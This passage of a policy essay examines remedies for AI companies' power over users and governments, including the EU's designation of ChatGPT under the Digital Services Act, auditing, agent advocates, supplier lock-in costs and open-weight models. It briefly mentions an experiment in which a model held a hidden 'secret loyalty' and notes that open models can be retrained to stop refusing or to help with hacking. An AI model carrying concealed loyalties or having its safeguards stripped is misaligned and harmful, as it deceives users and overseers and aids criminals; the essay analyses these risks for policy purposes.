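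Phone customers in many countries can keep their number when they change networks, which has made switching much easier. But a number works the same way on every network, while the notes one AI assistant keeps about a user may be of little use to another. A file of those notes would also be a target for thieves because it contains private details.

Portability does not make the user's current assistant more honest. A duty of loyalty would require the company to put her interests first when it acts for her, as a lawyer must. Britain's rules on financial advice give some idea of the likely effects. Since the end of 2012, they have barred advisers from taking commission from the firms whose investments they recommend. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, but advisers had to charge clients directly, and many people with small savings went without advice. If AI companies could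 not earn money from sellers, they might offer less to users who pay nothing.

When the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised proposals to impose such duties on social networks in 2019, they pointed out that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms its users. A court would also struggle to tell disloyalty from an honest mistake. A narrower ban on taking money for recommendations would be easier to enforce, since payments leave records.

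### Auditing ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. This makes it the first generative AI service to face the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared an average of about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal (2026).

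OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risk that its service spreads illegal content or harms elections, public security, fundamental rights, children or users' health. It must pay for independent yearly audits, publish a record of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Mondaq, *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, 2026).

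The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) says OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". Some reports gave earlier dates. For example, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT often answers without searching anything. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) says in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the rules probably apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when she discusses whom to vote for.

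The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. But platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post. Stan argues that calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its answers were someone else's content.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's duty to assess risks from "related systems" could also cover ordinary conversation, because the chat function could count as one of those systems. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot's wording influenced people far more than the order of the results. Auditors who checked only how ChatGPT finds and ranks sources could therefore miss the stronger influence.

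Audits have two further weaknesses. OpenAI will pay its own auditors, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP, and the auditors may need a model's training data to find a hidden bias, as the experiment on secret loyalties showed. Giving outside researchers access should help with the first weakness. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

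### Would agent advocates work?

Kapoor and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy for power over users, which is to give people agent advocates. Each would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and serve only her. Such an agent could read a shop's pages without showing her the advertisements or letting the shop track her. It could combine her feeds from several social networks, or deal directly with a seller's agent instead of going through a marketplace. It could also read an article, decide whether it was worth a few cents to her, and provably delete it if it wasn't, so the publisher would lose nothing.

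These agents would need capable open-weight models, since an agent built on OpenAI's model could stop working if OpenAI withdrew access. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that good enough models will run on people's own devices for some time, so the agents would also need affordable computing power. Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking the agents. Each agent would carry credentials showing what it can do and who is responsible for it, and clearing houses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

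Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections, including that the danger may never arise. Agents may remain too unreliable or expensive, websites may block agents that platforms control, and people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient. The researchers reply that even a partial risk justifies moving towards agent advocates. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why someone who is happy with ChatGPT would switch to one.

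Another objection is that agent advocates aren't feasible. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, the company that makes it may later find disloyalty more profitable, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. Kapoor and colleagues answer that agents have an advantage over those attempts. A new social network is useless until other people join, but an agent can work across existing networks from its first day, so a small company can start alone. This is their best argument, though it depends on whether the law allows such access, which is at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity's shopping agent.

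The hardest objection is that an agent that serves only its user will also serve a fraudster. Kapoor and colleagues accept that agent advocates do not solve this problem and may even embolden criminals. They still call the proposal, if supported by suitable safety rules, a Pareto improvement on the default path, making some people better off and nobody worse off. That claim is too strong, since a pensioner cheated by someone else's loyal agent is worse off.

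They also deny that clearing houses would become the new platforms, since each would perform only one function. But payment-card networks do little except process payments, and regulators have fought them over fees for decades. Agent advocates seem worth developing for ordinary tasks such as shopping, where mistakes are usually easy to correct, though none has yet worked on a large scale.

### Keeping a government able to leave

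A government can protect itself by using several suppliers, but a second supplier costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a benefits ministry is planning for five years. All the figures here are illustrative:

- Connecting and testing each supplier's model costs €3 million.
- Keeping a second supplier ready costs €0.4 million a year.
- There is a 5% chance each year that the main supplier becomes unavailable.
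- Disruption costs €4 million a month. It lasts six months with one supplier and two weeks with a second one ready.

The expected number of outages is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the expected costs are:

One supplier: €3m + 0.25 × €24m = €9m

Two suppliers: €6m + 5 × €0.4m + 0.25 × €2m = €8.5m

The second supplier is just worth having, but that result is fragile.

| Assumption | One supplier | Two suppliers |
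|---|---|---|
| 5% yearly risk, affecting only the main supplier | €9m | €8.5m |
| 2% yearly risk, affecting only the main supplier | €5.4m | €8.2m |
| 5% yearly risk, but half of the outages affect both | €9m | €11.25m |

In the last row, the second supplier also fails in half of the cases where the ministry needs it. That could happen if both models run on the same cloud or one foreign government can cut off both companies. A ministry should therefore care more about how independent its suppliers are than about how many it has. The calculation also leaves out bargaining power. If the ministry pays €10 million a year and a believable threat to leave gets it a 5% discount, it saves another €2.5 million over the five years.

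**A tested exit plan** is cheaper than a full second supplier. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to have such plans for suppliers of critical computer services. A ministry could test its own plan by regularly running old cases through another model and having caseworkers process a day's claims without any model. The day without a model would slow the work, but it would also preserve some of the skill caseworkers might otherwise lose. The main danger is that a busy office treats the exercise as a formality.

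**Contract terms** can deal with sudden changes. A ministry could require notice before an update and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one on past cases. It could also require the supplier to list the kinds of request its model will refuse, and to have the model refuse openly and pass the case to a person. The supplier could still refuse requests, but the ministry would know when it did. Such terms cannot stop the supplier's home government from ordering it to withdraw, and any compensation could come too late to keep benefits paid on time. Small countries may need to buy together to get terms that a large country could demand alone.

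**Open-weight models** offer better protection against withdrawal, because nobody else can switch off or alter a copy that the ministry runs on its own machines. The ministry has to pay for the machines and staff, and accept a model that is some months behind the best. It also still relies on others to release its next model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that access to the most capable open models depends on American executives and, for Chinese models, on the Communist Party's leaders.

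Narechania and Sitaraman are sceptical that open models will solve the wider problem, since such models don't address concentration in chips and cloud computing. Dominant platforms have also used open systems to strengthen their own position. Android's code is open, for example, but Google attached conditions to the app store that phone makers needed.

**Public AI** would reduce dependence on companies' decisions to release their models. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest public provision at several layers of the industry, as well as user-owned cooperatives. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model whose parameters and training methods are public. It was well behind the leading models, but a weaker public model can still be a useful fallback for tasks such as summarising a benefits file. Keeping it up to date year after year would be a burden, but the greater risk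 is that ministers start to control its answers about them, so an independent body should run it.

### When openness makes misuse easier

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block a customer and correct a flaw for everyone at once. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can't recall them, and people with the right skills can retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. A criminal could use similar methods to make a model help with hacking.

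Central control prevents some of this, but it also lets the company choose who gets the most capable tools. When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cyber models, the restrictions kept out many attackers, but also many hospitals and small countries with systems to defend.

Releasing models after a delay might be a reasonable compromise. By the time a model is a year old, defenders may have used better ones to fix the software flaws it can find. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because vaccinating a population takes longer than updating software.

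The same problem arises with Android. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps is much more useful than one that can't, but an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. The Commission therefore had a sound reason to allow certification for the five most sensitive features. Google would have less room to abuse certification if a body independent of both Google and its rivals set the tests and Gemini had to pass them too.

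Several other remedies largely avoid the conflict because they do not put more powerful tools in anyone's hands.

| Remedy | What others gain | Effect on safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Portable memory | The user's own notes | Little, if thieves can't get the file |
| Duty of loyalty | Nothing | Little, if the duty never requires help with a crime |
| Audits | Evidence of how the service behaves | Helpful, because auditors may find flaws |
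| A second supplier and a tested exit plan | Nothing new | Little, if both suppliers have good safeguards |
| Notice of updates | Time to test | Little, if urgent security fixes are exempt |
| Sharing search data | Anonymised searches | Little, though it creates a privacy risk |
| Opening phone features | The ability to read and operate apps | Weaker, unless someone checks the assistants |
| Agent advocates | An agent that no platform controls | Weaker, because no platform can stop a harmful task |
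| Open-weight models | The model itself | Weakest, because users can remove the safeguards |

A government could adopt the first five remedies before anyone settles how dangerous open models are. But they mostly restrict how a company uses its position without removing it from that position. They would also do little against a government that controlled every supplier in the country. Citizens would then need models that nobody could take away from them, which are also the hardest models to keep from criminals.
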